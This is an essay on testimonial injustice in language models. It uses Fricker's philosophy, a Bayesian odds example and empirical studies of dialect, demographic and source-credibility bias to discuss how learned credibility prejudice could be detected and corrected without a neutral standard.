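# How an AI model could correct learned prejudice about whom to believe when no neutral standard is available

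## The problem of correcting a prejudice about whom to believe

Testimonial injustice is the wrong a hearer does to a speaker by giving their word too little credibility because of prejudice. The philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) gave the term its standard definition. Developers train a large language model to predict human writing and then adjust it using human ratings of its answers. In the process, the model learns to treat some people's statements as more likely to be true than others'. If writers and raters have given a group of speakers too little credibility, the model can learn to do the same. Correcting this would be fairly routine if developers had an unprejudiced judge to copy or settled facts to check against. Often they have neither, and the people who correct the model may share the prejudice they are trying to remove.

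### Fricker's account

Fricker's opening case comes from Anthony Minghella's screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé, Dickie Greenleaf, because Ripley has Dickie's rings and Dickie had told her he would never take them off. Dickie's father, Herbert, replies, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." Fricker allows that Herbert may well mean kindly, and he badly wants to know what happened to his son. But his view of women as intuitive rather than rational keeps him from finding out. It also wrongs Marge, because he treats her as someone who could not know such a thing.

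A harsher case comes from Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which an all-white jury in 1935 Alabama tries Tom Robinson, a black man, for rape. His lawyer proves that the attacker led with the left fist, and Robinson's left arm is disabled, but the jury convicts him anyway. Fricker insists that the jurors sincerely believe he is guilty. Prejudice has distorted their judgement, so urging them to judge honestly doesn't help, because they would still rely on that same judgement.

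A credibility judgment estimates how likely a speaker's statement is to be true, given who the speaker is and what else the hearer knows. A credibility deficit is less belief than the speaker's actual reliability warrants, and a credibility excess is more. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi, 2026) represents the speaker's reliability as r and the credibility the hearer assigns as c, so testimonial injustice involves c < r, and the size of the deficit is |r − c|.

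A credibility deficit alone is not a testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense. She imagines a philosopher of ethics who looks up an acquaintance online, finds his name under medical sciences and takes him for a doctor. He is actually an ethicist who works in a medical department. When he offers a view on a debate in ethics, the philosopher gives it less weight than she would give a colleague's. Fricker calls this an innocent error. She holds that even a careless web search would not make it a testimonial injustice, because the ethical fault has to come from prejudice.

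She also denies that a single instance of excess credibility wrongs anybody as a knower, although a lifetime of flattery might eventually ruin a person's judgement and so wrong him. In her view, credibility is not a scarce good that people must share out. But Quaresmini and colleagues point out that ranking and recommendation systems distribute attention, which is scarce, so unearned credit for some users can directly cause a deficit for others. Something similar happens whenever two speakers contradict each other and a hearer has to choose between them.

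The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* recounts a case that Fricker takes from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. Solomon grows up in a small rural community where everyone thinks women are poor at abstract reasoning, and he meets no evidence against it. His belief is false but not irrational. He then goes to university and studies beside very capable women, and he would be prejudiced if he kept the belief. For Fricker, the central kind of prejudicial stereotype resists counter-evidence because of an ethically bad emotional investment. The problem arises for a language model even if it has no such investment, because the speaker loses the same credit whether or not anyone is to blame. Here, *learned credibility prejudice* means any deficit or excess of credibility that is tied to a speaker's social group and that a model has absorbed from prejudiced discourse.

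### How a model learns whom to believe

The first way a model can learn such a prejudice is by predicting text. If writers routinely follow one group's statements with doubt or contradiction, a model predicts the next words better when it expects that response. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) isolated a version of this process in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They further trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on invented definitions, each linking a nonsense alias to a famous person, and on questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition carried one of two random strings, which stood for two sources. Definitions from one source always agreed with the answers, while definitions from the other never did. In a second round, the model received only new definitions, with nothing to check them against. When later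 questioned, it was more likely to answer as though a definition were true if it came from the source that had agreed before. The differences were small but statistically significant.

In that experiment, "reliable" means consistent with the rest of the training data, which is nearly the same as being accurate when the rest of the data is accurate. But if most writers disbelieved a group and wrote accordingly, the same process would mark the group's speakers as unreliable, because so much other text would contradict them.

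More training text may not remove such errors. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured the probability a model gave to the correct answer as a share of the total for that answer and every wrong one his generator could produce. A model that merely copied the frequencies in its data would score 50%. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main comparison, with 86 million parameters, scored 59.0%. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, models of every size scored between 43.5% and 48.8%, so they showed no preference for the truth. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the length of the answers. One false rule of a different construction fared worse, so consistency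 does not always protect an error. These were small models doing arithmetic and algebra, and applying the results to prejudice is an inference, but "discount what members of this group say" resembles a consistent rule much more than random noise.

Counting words will not reveal what a model has learned, either. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) finds that models' rankings of news sources do not match the sources' *co-occurrence* with the phrase "journalistic standards", meaning the number of documents in likely training collections that contain both.

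Human ratings are the second route. As Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, explains, a developer samples several answers to a prompt and asks a person to rank them. The rankings train a second program, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

Suppose that, 70% of the time, raters prefer an answer that doubts a certain kind of speaker to one that accepts her word. The formula then scores the doubting answer higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and further training pushes the language model towards higher-scoring answers. The score reflects only how often raters preferred the doubting answer, not why. They may have known something about the case or shared Herbert Greenleaf's view of women. Elle found that seven openly available reward models consistently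 matched some groups' opinions better than others', and that some of the models rewarded stereotypes.

Ratings can give a model a prejudice, and they are also the most common *correction signal*, meaning anything developers use to change a model's judgments. Other correction signals include written principles, self-criticism and data about outcomes.

### Two groups of speakers

For example, speakers from groups A and B might both be right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, while a model has learned to expect 80% accuracy from A and 60% from B. How much should a single report change the model's belief about the answer?

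The calculation is easier with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.50 corresponds to odds of 1. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, a report multiplies the odds by the chance that the speaker would make it if the claim were true, divided by the chance that she would make it if the claim were false. For a speaker who is right 80% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, the multiplier is 0.8/0.2 = 4. For a speaker whom the model rates at 60%, it is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The probability equals the odds divided by the odds plus one, so an A report raises a claim from 0.50 to 4/5 = 0.80, and a B report raises it to 1.5/2.5 = 0.60.

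The odds from independent reports multiply. Three B speakers who agree therefore produce odds of 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375, or a probability of 0.77, which is still lower than the probability from one A speaker alone.

| Reports, starting from even odds | Model's odds | Model's probability | Probability if B also counted at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One A for the claim | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One B for | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
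| Two B for | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Three B for | 3.375 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| One A for, one B against | 2.67 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| One A for, two B against | 1.78 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| One A for, three B against | 1.19 | 0.54 | 0.06 |

The discount does most harm when A and B speakers disagree. When one A speaker affirms a claim and three B speakers deny it, the model still leans slightly towards the A speaker. If it credited B speakers fairly, it would think the claim almost certainly false. The gap in learned reliability is 20 points, but on the log-odds scale, where independent reports add up, one A report weighs about 3.4 times as much as one B report. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) uses the same log-odds calculation as a benchmark for how far a hint from a source of stated reliability should move a language model.

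Acceptance thresholds make the problem worse. Fricker observes that prejudice usually lowers a hearer's confidence in a statement slightly, and seldom makes the hearer reject a plainly believable statement outright. Sometimes that slight drop is enough to keep the statement below the level at which the hearer accepts it. If the model repeats a claim as fact only when its confidence is above 0.75, it takes one A speaker or three B speakers to get a claim accepted.

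### Detecting, measuring and removing the prejudice

"Correcting" a model like this one covers several jobs, and a method that does one of them well can be useless for the next.

Detecting a prejudice means showing that the model treats speakers differently without good reason. The natural way to check is a swap test, which changes only the description of the speaker and compares the model's judgments of the same statement. In the example, changing the speaker from A to B lowers the answer from 0.80 to 0.60. This shows that the model treats A and B differently, but whether that is prejudice depends on how reliable they are, which the test doesn't measure.

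Measuring a model's prejudice requires knowing how often each group is actually right, which is the information that is missing. Suppose a model has learned to treat group A as right 80% of the time and group B as right 60% of the time. If both groups are really right 80% of the time, the model underrates B by 20 points. If both are right 60% of the time, it overrates A by 20 points, and if both are right 70% of the time, it is off by 10 points on each. The learned figures might also be correct. Average scores can be misleading too. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that leading reward models favour the anti-stereotypical sentence on race and religion and the stereotypical one on gender and profession, so an overall bias score near zero reflects opposite biases cancelling out.

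The direction of the error matters even when the same people are worse off. Suppose the model correctly rated B at 80% but overrated A at 95%. A report from A would multiply the odds by 19, and if one A speaker and one B speaker contradicted each other, the model would give A's claim a probability of 0.83. B speakers would lose such disputes even though the model doesn't underrate them, so raising B's figure would be the wrong repair.

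Removing the prejudice means changing the model so that its judgments match the right figures. Equal treatment is not enough, because a developer could close the gap by lowering A's figure to 60%, which would pass every swap test but give both groups less credit than they have earned. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result, in which a model told to ignore participants' descriptions declined 63 to 93% of every group, including people with no description. Deleting the group label also helps little if the model can guess the group from how a speaker writes, much as a human listener reacts to an accent.

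### What may be missing

All of this would be easier with a *neutral reference standard*, a judge, dataset or rule that everyone knows to be free of the prejudice being corrected. People who say no such standard is available can mean quite different things.

The lack of a neutral standard may mean that there is no unprejudiced judge. In *To Kill a Mockingbird*, another jury of twelve white men from Maycomb County would have shared the prejudice of the jury that convicted Tom Robinson. Professional raters may be prejudiced too. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) compares the credit that models give to news outlets with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a private service, and describes those ratings as contested and centred on the English-speaking world. It therefore treats a match as agreement with one professional standard, not as proof that the model is right about any outlet.

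The missing standard may instead be *gold-standard data*, statements whose truth someone has established independently of anyone's credibility judgment. With enough of them, a judge's prejudice would matter less, because one could count how often B speakers were right. One could also test the model's *calibration*, the match between stated reliability and observed frequency. If a calibrated model trusts a group at 60%, the group's members are right 60% of the time. But much testimony concerns things that left no other trace, such as what a doctor said in a closed room or how an employer treated a cleaner.

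The third possible gap is the lack of an agreed norm of fair credit, which would remain even if all the facts were known. Fricker thinks it is obvious that a hearer must match credibility to the evidence that the speaker is offering the truth. Quaresmini and colleagues' formula instead compares credibility with the speaker's reliability. The two standards give different results for Solomon in his village, because his evidence supports a low estimate of women's abstract reasoning although their actual ability is higher. Similarly, a model that has read only prejudiced text might meet the evidence standard with an estimate of 60%, even though that estimate is 20 points off by the reliability standard.

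Fricker offers another possible standard. Where a group lacks shared words for its experience, as women did before the term "sexual harassment" existed, she wants the hearer to give the speaker more credibility to compensate, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Calibration also raises a problem of its own. Suppose B speakers were right less often on some subject because schools and employers had kept them away from it. A perfectly calibrated model would then believe every B speaker less on that subject because of the exclusion, including those who know it well. People would disagree about whether this is accuracy or a second injury, and more data would not settle the disagreement.

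### The bias paradox

The difficulty about norms has an older, more general form. In the 1980s, feminist historians, sociologists, economists and biologists showed how male dominance had distorted their fields. Some feminist philosophers attacked the ideal of objectivity itself. They argued that all human knowledge is partial because the knower's circumstances limit it, so nobody has a neutral standpoint.

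Louise Antony, a philosopher sympathetic to both criticisms, noticed that they undermine each other. If impartiality is a bad ideal and every standpoint is partial, on what grounds can anyone criticize men's partiality, or any other bias? She named this the bias paradox in the 1990s and restated it in *The Importance of Being Partial* (Antony 2022). *The bias paradox* identifies the two commitments that produce it: the rejection of impartial objectivity, and the wish to assert that women's oppression is real. Whoever holds both seems forced either to readmit pure impartiality or to accept that no bias is worse than another. According to *The bias paradox*, anyone who gives up the ideal of a perfectly neutral knower faces the same choice, not only feminists.

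Antony argues that a judge with no biases at all would know less. Any finite body of evidence fits infinitely many hypotheses, and a learner who favours none of them cannot begin to learn. Hearers likewise need generalisations about speakers, for instance that family doctors tend to be right about common illnesses. A model with no expectations about anybody would have to give every speaker a 50% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question. The multiplier would be 0.5/0.5 = 1, so the odds would never change and the model would learn nothing from testimony. Correcting prejudice therefore has to mean removing some biases and keeping others, which requires a way to tell them apart. Antony suggests that the difference lies in the environments where people exercise their biases, not in where the biases come from.

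The answer looks easy in the example of groups A and B only because the example stipulates that B speakers are right 80% of the time. Nobody inside the situation knows that figure. A rater from group A may think 60% is about right and a B speaker may say 80%, but neither has a neutral standpoint. On ordinary factual questions, discounting what B speakers say is still a mistake, whoever is judging, and the paradox mainly calls into question whether anyone can show that. The paradox is more serious when the standard itself is in dispute, as when people disagree about whether a remark was degrading.

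### Why the question arises for an AI that aggregates views

People have long lived with prejudiced hearers, but developers now propose to put a single hearer, an AI model, between very large numbers of speakers and the institutions that make decisions. The attraction is speed and scale. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, recall a public consultation on how the United States should allocate donated kidneys, which took 20 years to produce a rule that doctors and patient groups both praised. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, note that citizens' assemblies typically seat 50 to 200 people, whereas a language model can summarise thousands of contributions.

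The Habermas Machine, a system that several of Tessler's co-authors helped to build, is a detailed example. Members of a group write down their opinions on a question. One model drafts candidate group statements, for instance 32 of them. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The members then write criticisms, and the process runs again. In the original experiments, participants endorsed the resulting statements more than those written by human mediators.

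The voting rule treats the members as equals, but the system makes choices about whom to believe before anyone votes. Suppose that some residents write that a clinic turned them away. A draft can state that the clinic turns patients away, state that some residents feel unwelcome there, or leave the matter out. Each choice gives the same testimony a different amount of credit, and members can vote only on the drafts they are given. Tessler and colleagues report that the first round of statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and that the revised statements tended to overweight the minority. This result is reassuring about how the system treats opinions, but it does not test whether the system gives credit to what minority members report as fact.

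Enríquez and colleagues maintain that this kind of summarising does not require the AI to make judgments on anyone's behalf. That seems too hopeful, because a summary has to leave out so much, and they also warn that minority views are often under-represented in training text and the summaries models write. A model with the discount in the example would also apply it in every consultation it handled. Officials who read only the summary could not tell that three B speakers had counted for less than one A speaker.

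There are four views on what should correct such a model. The first is that the model can find the fault through reflection, by testing its judgments against one another and against principles it already accepts. The second is that verified outcomes should correct it, so that speakers gain or lose credibility according to how often their statements prove true. The third is that the people the model disbelieves should correct it, because they are the ones who know what it has been getting wrong. The fourth is that the standard should come from idealized deliberation, meaning what people would conclude if they reasoned together under better conditions than they now have.

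## What is known about whom language models believe

All four views assume that models have learned to believe some speakers more than others without good reason. The evidence for this comes mostly from swap tests, and much of it is indirect. Researchers have more often recorded something close to belief, such as the adjectives a model attaches to a speaker or how much money it would lend her, than how far the model accepts a particular statement.

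### Dialect

People can find a speaker less credible because of their dialect, even when nobody mentions race. In one experiment, listeners found a Black speaker giving an alibi less trustworthy, and more criminal, when the speaker used African American English instead of standard American English. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) cite that result and look for the same reaction in language models. They gave models short texts in either dialect ("I be so happy" or "I am so happy") and asked what the writer was like. They tested 12 versions of five models, the newest being GPT-4.

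The five adjectives that the older models tied most closely to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the top five that Americans chose for African Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951. When asked about African Americans by name, the same models gave much more positive answers. The contrast was sharpest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained on human ratings. The adjectives they associated most strongly with the group's name were all positive, while those for the dialect were all negative. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs and, in invented murder cases, chose the death penalty for them more often.

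Larger models were no less prejudiced about dialect, and training on human ratings widened the gap between their open and hidden attitudes. The gap probably widened because raters can mark down an openly racist answer, but they see only that answer and cannot tell whether the model would have judged the same writer differently in another dialect.

These models are now old, but the pattern persists in weaker form. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten models with downloadable weights on 260 sentences, each in four varieties of English. They asked each model to judge the speaker as a tenant, neighbour or roommate, and compared the probability of each adjective with its probability for standard American English. Negative adjectives were roughly 17% more likely for African American English and 13% more likely for Nigerian Pidgin. The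 standardised effects are small (d = 0.18 and 0.12, where 0.2 is conventionally "small"). In the tenant setting, the models were also less likely to describe speakers of African American English as "trustworthy" and "reliable".

Two checks make the result less clear-cut. When Abdullah and Orji replaced the sentences with trivial facts, such as whether a person likes red or blue, the probabilities of the adjectives still changed, and dialect changed them only modestly more. For tenants who wrote in Nigerian Pidgin, "unreliable" became more likely, but the probability of "reliable" rose further, which looks more like an erratic response to an unfamiliar variety than a consistent prejudice against its speakers. For African American English, the negative word in such a pair usually rose more.

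The models gave Nigerian Standard English, the formal variety, fewer negative adjectives than standard American English in all three settings. Abdullah and Orji describe its speakers as penalised when the model judges them as neighbours or roommates, but their overall averages in those two settings combine good and bad adjectives, and are negative mainly because the models applied fewer bad ones. The models treated two ways of writing from the same country in opposite ways, so hostility to Nigerians cannot be the whole explanation. The prestige of the variety also seems to matter.

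Part of the cause may be how developers assemble and adjust training data. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), quality filters disproportionately remove African American English, leaving it in 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. The same review cites a finding that reward models tend to score text in the dialect lower and are about 4% less accurate on it on average. A model trained on such scores would learn to avoid the dialect, regardless of what its speakers reported.

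### People described in words

In other experiments, researchers tell the model explicitly who the person is. Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, described a person to five models from OpenAI and Google and asked for a decision that required trust, such as how much to lend a friend starting a business or how many hours to leave a child with a babysitter. The descriptions varied the person's competence, benevolence and integrity (each high or low), as well as gender, age and religion. The 144 combinations were each repeated 12 times in five scenarios on five models, for a total of 43,200 runs. About 1,000 people answered the same questions.

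The person's character affected the models' judgments most. When the person was a senior manager, the models' competence ratings differed by 3.58 points on a five-point scale between the high and low descriptions, compared with 1.57 points for human participants. One good quality also raised people's ratings of the others, while the models rated the three traits more independently. Demographic details made almost no difference in the manager scenario.

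They made a large difference when money was involved. The table shows how much the recommended loan changes, in dollars, when one detail changes and the ratings of character stay fixed. Asterisks mark differences that chance could easily explain.

| Change in the description | GPT-5 | GPT-4o mini | o3-mini | Gemini Flash | Gemini Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man instead of woman | +5,415 | +2,676 | +7,302 | +1,912 | +7,684 | −4,270* |
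| Aged 60 instead of 20 | +23,155 | +16,626 | +34,683 | +10,788 | +14,517 | −4,174* |
| Jewish instead of Christian | +3,017* | +1,749 | +13,860 | +2,619 | +13,094 | +4,518* |
| Muslim instead of Christian | −6,156 | −4,955 | −554* | −275* | +925* | +3,746* |

The figures may understate the effect of identity. The character ratings came from the models themselves, so if a model rated women as less competent and lent them less for that reason, the reduction would count as an effect of competence rather than gender.

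Lerman and Dover conclude that the models are more biased than people. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because each human scenario had only about 200 participants. The participants' estimated preference for women, $4,270, is about as large as the models' preference for men, but their answers varied so much that this estimate could be noise.

The models also favor different groups in different situations. GPT-5 lent Muslims less than Christians but recommended donating $113 more to a Muslim's charity. Three of the five models would join a female trip guide for longer than a male one. A possible explanation is that the same stereotype can help someone in one role and hurt her in another. In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) used a game in which one player sends money and the other decides how much to return. They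 found that stereotypes of warmth and competence predicted how GPT-4.1's expectations varied with the player's description.

### The same statement from different speakers

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) came closer to testing whom models believe than a study of lending decisions does, because it kept each statement fixed and changed its supposed author. Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics. Each model then scored its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, including no author, "a person", and a person from China, France or the United States, for a total of 192,000 assessments.

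When no author was named, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of judge and writer. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered average agreement in all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner, itself a Chinese model, had the largest overall drop, at 6.2 points. On international politics, agreement fell by 24.4 points for DeepSeek Reasoner, 14.2 for Grok 2, and only 2.6 for o3-mini.

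DeepSeek Reasoner rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the statement came from "a person" and 0% when it came from a person from China, on the ground that a Chinese person should hold Beijing's position. Grok 2's agreement with a statement favouring universal public healthcare similarly fell from 95% to 0% when the statement came from an American. Germani and Spitale therefore attribute the effect to an assumption that people share their government's view, not to hostility. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek Reasoner and Mistral agreed slightly more with Chinese authors and slightly less with American ones.

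If that explanation is right, people who disagree with their own government lose the most credibility. A model would trust a dissident less for saying something unexpected from someone like her, though she may well have the most to report. But the statements in the experiment were opinions, so it doesn't show that a model would also doubt her account of something she had seen.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested factual claims. They built 7,440 pairs of tables about invented people, places and organisations, with each pair disagreeing on one fact, such as a person's nationality. They first measured the probability that a model would choose the answer in table A with no sources named, and then attributed the tables to two different sources. The source preference is the change,

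P(A with sources named) − P(A with no sources named).

Subtracting the second term removes any bias the model already had toward one of the answers. Because everything was invented, the model had no basis for determining which table was right.

Thirteen models with downloadable weights generally believed government agencies most, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media accounts least. Eleven of the 13 ranked both agencies and newspapers above both private individuals and social media accounts. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Personal characteristics had only weak effects. Most models slightly preferred women to men, although studies of people have found that they consider men more credible.

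For someone with a complaint about a public agency, the first result is more worrying than the last is reassuring. In a dispute between a tenant and a housing office, the model would favour the office before it had any other information. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but add that marginalised individuals can be more credible than the institutional view in some areas.

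Repetition could overturn the ranking. When the same social media account's table appeared twice against one table from a government agency, every model switched to the account, and the average shift was 30 percentage points. When two different accounts backed a single table, the shift was only 6 points. The odds calculation in the previous section requires nearly the reverse, since only independent reports should add weight. A well-placed speaker would gain much more from being quoted on many pages than a group whose members each speak once would gain from agreeing with one another.

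Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% in one small model by training it further and instructing it to consider credibility. They trained the model to match its own original ranking of sources, so the method made that ranking more stable but did not test whether it was justified.

The phrase that introduces a report affects how much weight models give it. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a new piece of information and measured how far it moved their probability for a related claim. The 15 set-ups included recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In 13 of them, "Someone said that" moved the probability 2.0 to 8.9 points less than "Here is something else you learned", where typical movements were between 16 and 29 points. Hearsay deserves some discount, though Jhang makes no claim about how much. A swap test that replaces "a doctor noted"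 with "a patient said" changes the verb as well as the speaker, so an effect of the verb may be mistaken for prejudice.

### Popular sources and reliable ones

Few of these experiments include an independent measure of how much the source deserves to be believed. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) has one for news outlets, a reliability score that combines several existing sets of ratings. The researchers asked a model a question with a numerical answer, then told it that a named outlet had given a figure. This figure was the true answer, or the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, two or three. They then asked the question again and measured how far the model's answer had moved. The study covered 132 real outlets and 13 models in nearly 670,000 trials.

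A model that used its sources well would move further for more reliable outlets, but the correlation between reliability and the size of the move was only 0.03. The correlation with popularity was 0.07, about twice as large but still weak, since it accounts for only about half of one percent of the variation. Given two outlets of different reliability, the models moved further for the more reliable one 51 or 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Larger and newer models were better at resisting false figures but no better at telling outlets apart.

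A difference in tasks may explain why this result seems to conflict with the clear ranking in *Whose Facts Win?*. In that paper, two labelled sources contradicted each other about something the model knew nothing about, so it had only the labels to go on. Here, one outlet contradicted an answer the model had already given. Models may favour the more official of two sources and still pay little attention to who is correcting them.

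Ashkinaze and colleagues also found that models made the best use of outside figures on the sets of questions they already answered well. The models' own answers were much less accurate for countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich nations. If the first finding also holds across countries, models will be worst at learning from people in the places they know least about, even though those people have the most to teach them.

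### Stated trust and the trust models act on

Asking a model whom it trusts is the easiest way to look for prejudice, but the answers can mislead. Schuster and colleagues asked 13 models which of two sources was more credible, using 15 kinds of contrast, and compared the answers with the models' earlier choices between conflicting tables. In 139 of the 195 cases, the stated preference was in the same direction as the choices but stronger. In 38, it was in the opposite direction. For instance, two models favoured younger people when facts conflicted but older people when asked directly.

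Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models could partly distinguish reliable outlets from unreliable ones but often failed to apply those judgments. When the models were told to rate each outlet before answering again, their ratings matched the outside scores moderately well, with a correlation of 0.41. They then used those ratings only in part, with a correlation of 0.46 between an outlet's rating and how far the model's answer moved.

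The most detailed comparison is between human experts and algorithms. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight models in mid-2024 to rate their trust in each, from 1 to 100, on 27 tasks such as diagnosing disease and recommending films. Every model rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points. The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, with the actual outcomes, and told them to bet $100 on one of the two. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the human was the better predictor in half the trials. In this test, the models leaned towards the algorithm. In 35 of 48 pairings of model and task, they were significantly more likely to bet on the better predictor when it was the algorithm than when it was the human.

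Newer models have largely lost this fault. When Bo and colleagues repeated the work in January 2026 with six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average gap in stated trust was close to zero. Their regressions imply that when the human expert was better, a smaller model backed the human about 31% of the time in 2024 and 93% in 2026. A slight lean towards algorithms may remain in the bets (p = 0.06). Models now favour algorithms slightly more in their ratings than in their bets, the reverse of the earlier mismatch. The size and direction of a bias can change within two years, so older results, including most of those on gender and nationality, are a poor guide to current models.

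### From a difference to a deficit

The 2024 betting experiment comes closest to measuring a credibility deficit. The model was shown that the expert had been right nine times in ten, yet it often backed a less accurate predictor. But human experts are not a disadvantaged social group. The news study also includes a measure of reliability, but that measure depends on the judgment of professional raters, and the study doesn't cover social groups either.

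The experiments that do vary dialect, gender, age, religion or nationality have no such measure. In *Whose Facts Win?* the speakers are invented, so they have no track record that a model could misjudge. In the loan scenario, founders aged 60 might repay more often than founders aged 20, and then some of the extra money would reflect a sound prediction. No one can convert a few thousand dollars, or a 17% rise in unflattering adjectives, into a probability that the person is telling the truth.

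Even without a neutral standard, some differences look more like prejudice than others. The dialect result looks most like prejudice, because many of the paired texts mean the same thing and the older models' associations match stereotypes that Americans reported in the 1930s. The slight preference for women when factual claims conflict is harder to classify. It could be unwarranted, a fair reflection of who tends to be accurate, or a by-product of training against sexism.

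Researchers could settle more of this by applying the procedure that Ashkinaze and colleagues used for news outlets to people. They would need factual statements by members of different groups, knowledge of which statements were true, and a record of how much each statement changed the model's answer when the model was told who made it. Comparing those changes with how often each group was right would directly measure whether the model believes any group too little or too much.

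## The view that reflection can correct the prejudice

On the reflection view, a judge without such a measurement can still find the prejudice by testing its beliefs against one another and changing the ones that don't fit. The case for this view is strongest when some of the judge's beliefs are fair and conflict with the prejudiced ones. For example, the older models that Hofmann and colleagues tested rated African Americans well when the group was named but badly when only dialect indicated it. A judge that holds both attitudes has a reason to doubt one of them.

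Some reflection also seems unavoidable. Anyone who wants to correct the judge by looking at outcomes or listening to the people it disbelieves must still decide which outcomes count and which people to listen to, and they can only use their present beliefs to decide.

### Fricker's corrective virtue

Fricker's remedy for testimonial injustice is a virtue, a settled disposition to give speakers the credibility they deserve. A few hearers have this virtue naively, because they never picked up the prejudice, but everyone else has to correct for it. *Engaging Epistemically with the Other* (Carmona, 2022) explains that Fricker's hearer first suspects that prejudice is lowering her estimate of a speaker's credibility, then raises the estimate to what it would have been without the prejudice.

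The hearer cannot look that level up, but a developer can estimate it for a model. In the example of groups A and B, the developer could run a swap test and use the 80% that the model gives A speakers as the target for B. This target is right only if the model credits A speakers correctly. If it gives them too much credit, the correction will make it give B speakers the same excess.

Fricker recognises that a hearer often won't know how much to correct for prejudice. The hearer may then have to judge more tentatively, suspend judgment or look for more evidence. Suppose the model thinks it equally likely that B speakers are right 60% or 80% of the time. One B speaker's report then raises the probability of a claim from 0.50 to 0.70, which is better than the 0.60 it would reach if the model assumed 60%. But if the model repeats claims as fact only above 0.75, it still won't repeat this one.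 Suspending judgment also disadvantages the speaker, since nobody will act on what she reported.

Looking for more evidence is more promising. Carmona imagines a physics teacher, Magan, who assumes that girls aren't really interested in physics. After a group presentation, he has the impression that Neetu, the only girl in the class, doesn't understand the work as a whole. Before marking her down, he asks her a question that she could answer only if she did understand it, and she answers it well. Carmona points out that Magan needn't suspect himself of prejudice to do this. He might be a careful grader who likes to have reasons for his marks. Routinely asking every student such a question can therefore catch an error he would never have found by examining his own mind. The question works so well here because Magan knows the right answer. Someone who hears an account of what happened in a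 closed room can ask for more detail, but has no answer to check it against.

Fricker thinks a hearer can learn with practice to correct for familiar prejudices without thinking about it, while unfamiliar ones still need deliberate reflection. She also believes a prejudiced first impression can fade as the hearer gets to know the speaker, sometimes within one conversation. A model that reads a single short statement from each of several thousand people can't get to know them in this way.

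### Rebuilding the ship at sea

Fricker says what hearers should do once they suspect a prejudice, and *reflective equilibrium*, a method from moral philosophy, helps to explain how they could come to suspect it. John Rawls named the method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), building on Nelson Goodman's account of how people justify rules of logic. A person starts with her considered judgments, which are those she reaches about particular cases calmly and with nothing to gain. She then looks for general principles that would account for them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she revises whichever she has less reason to keep, and she continues until her principles and judgments agree. She may revise any belief, and none has to be justified by an outside standard.

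The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath had earlier compared people who revise their knowledge to sailors who can never dock and must rebuild their ship at sea. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on others. This offers a way out of the bias paradox, because a judge can replace a prejudiced belief without a neutral standpoint if enough of its other beliefs are sound.

Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that the method might only reshuffle a person's prejudices. The same year, Norman Daniels defended a wider version in which the person also weighs background theories, such as accounts of how people form beliefs and how societies work. He required that these theories have some support apart from the verdicts under review, because otherwise they would add nothing to those verdicts.

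The example of groups A and B shows why this requirement matters. Suppose the model believes that belonging to A or B has no effect on a person's honesty. It reviews its past verdicts and finds that it raised the probability of claims to 0.80 on an A speaker's word but to 0.60 on a B speaker's, even when the statements were alike. If the two groups are also equally well informed, that belief and these verdicts can't both be right.

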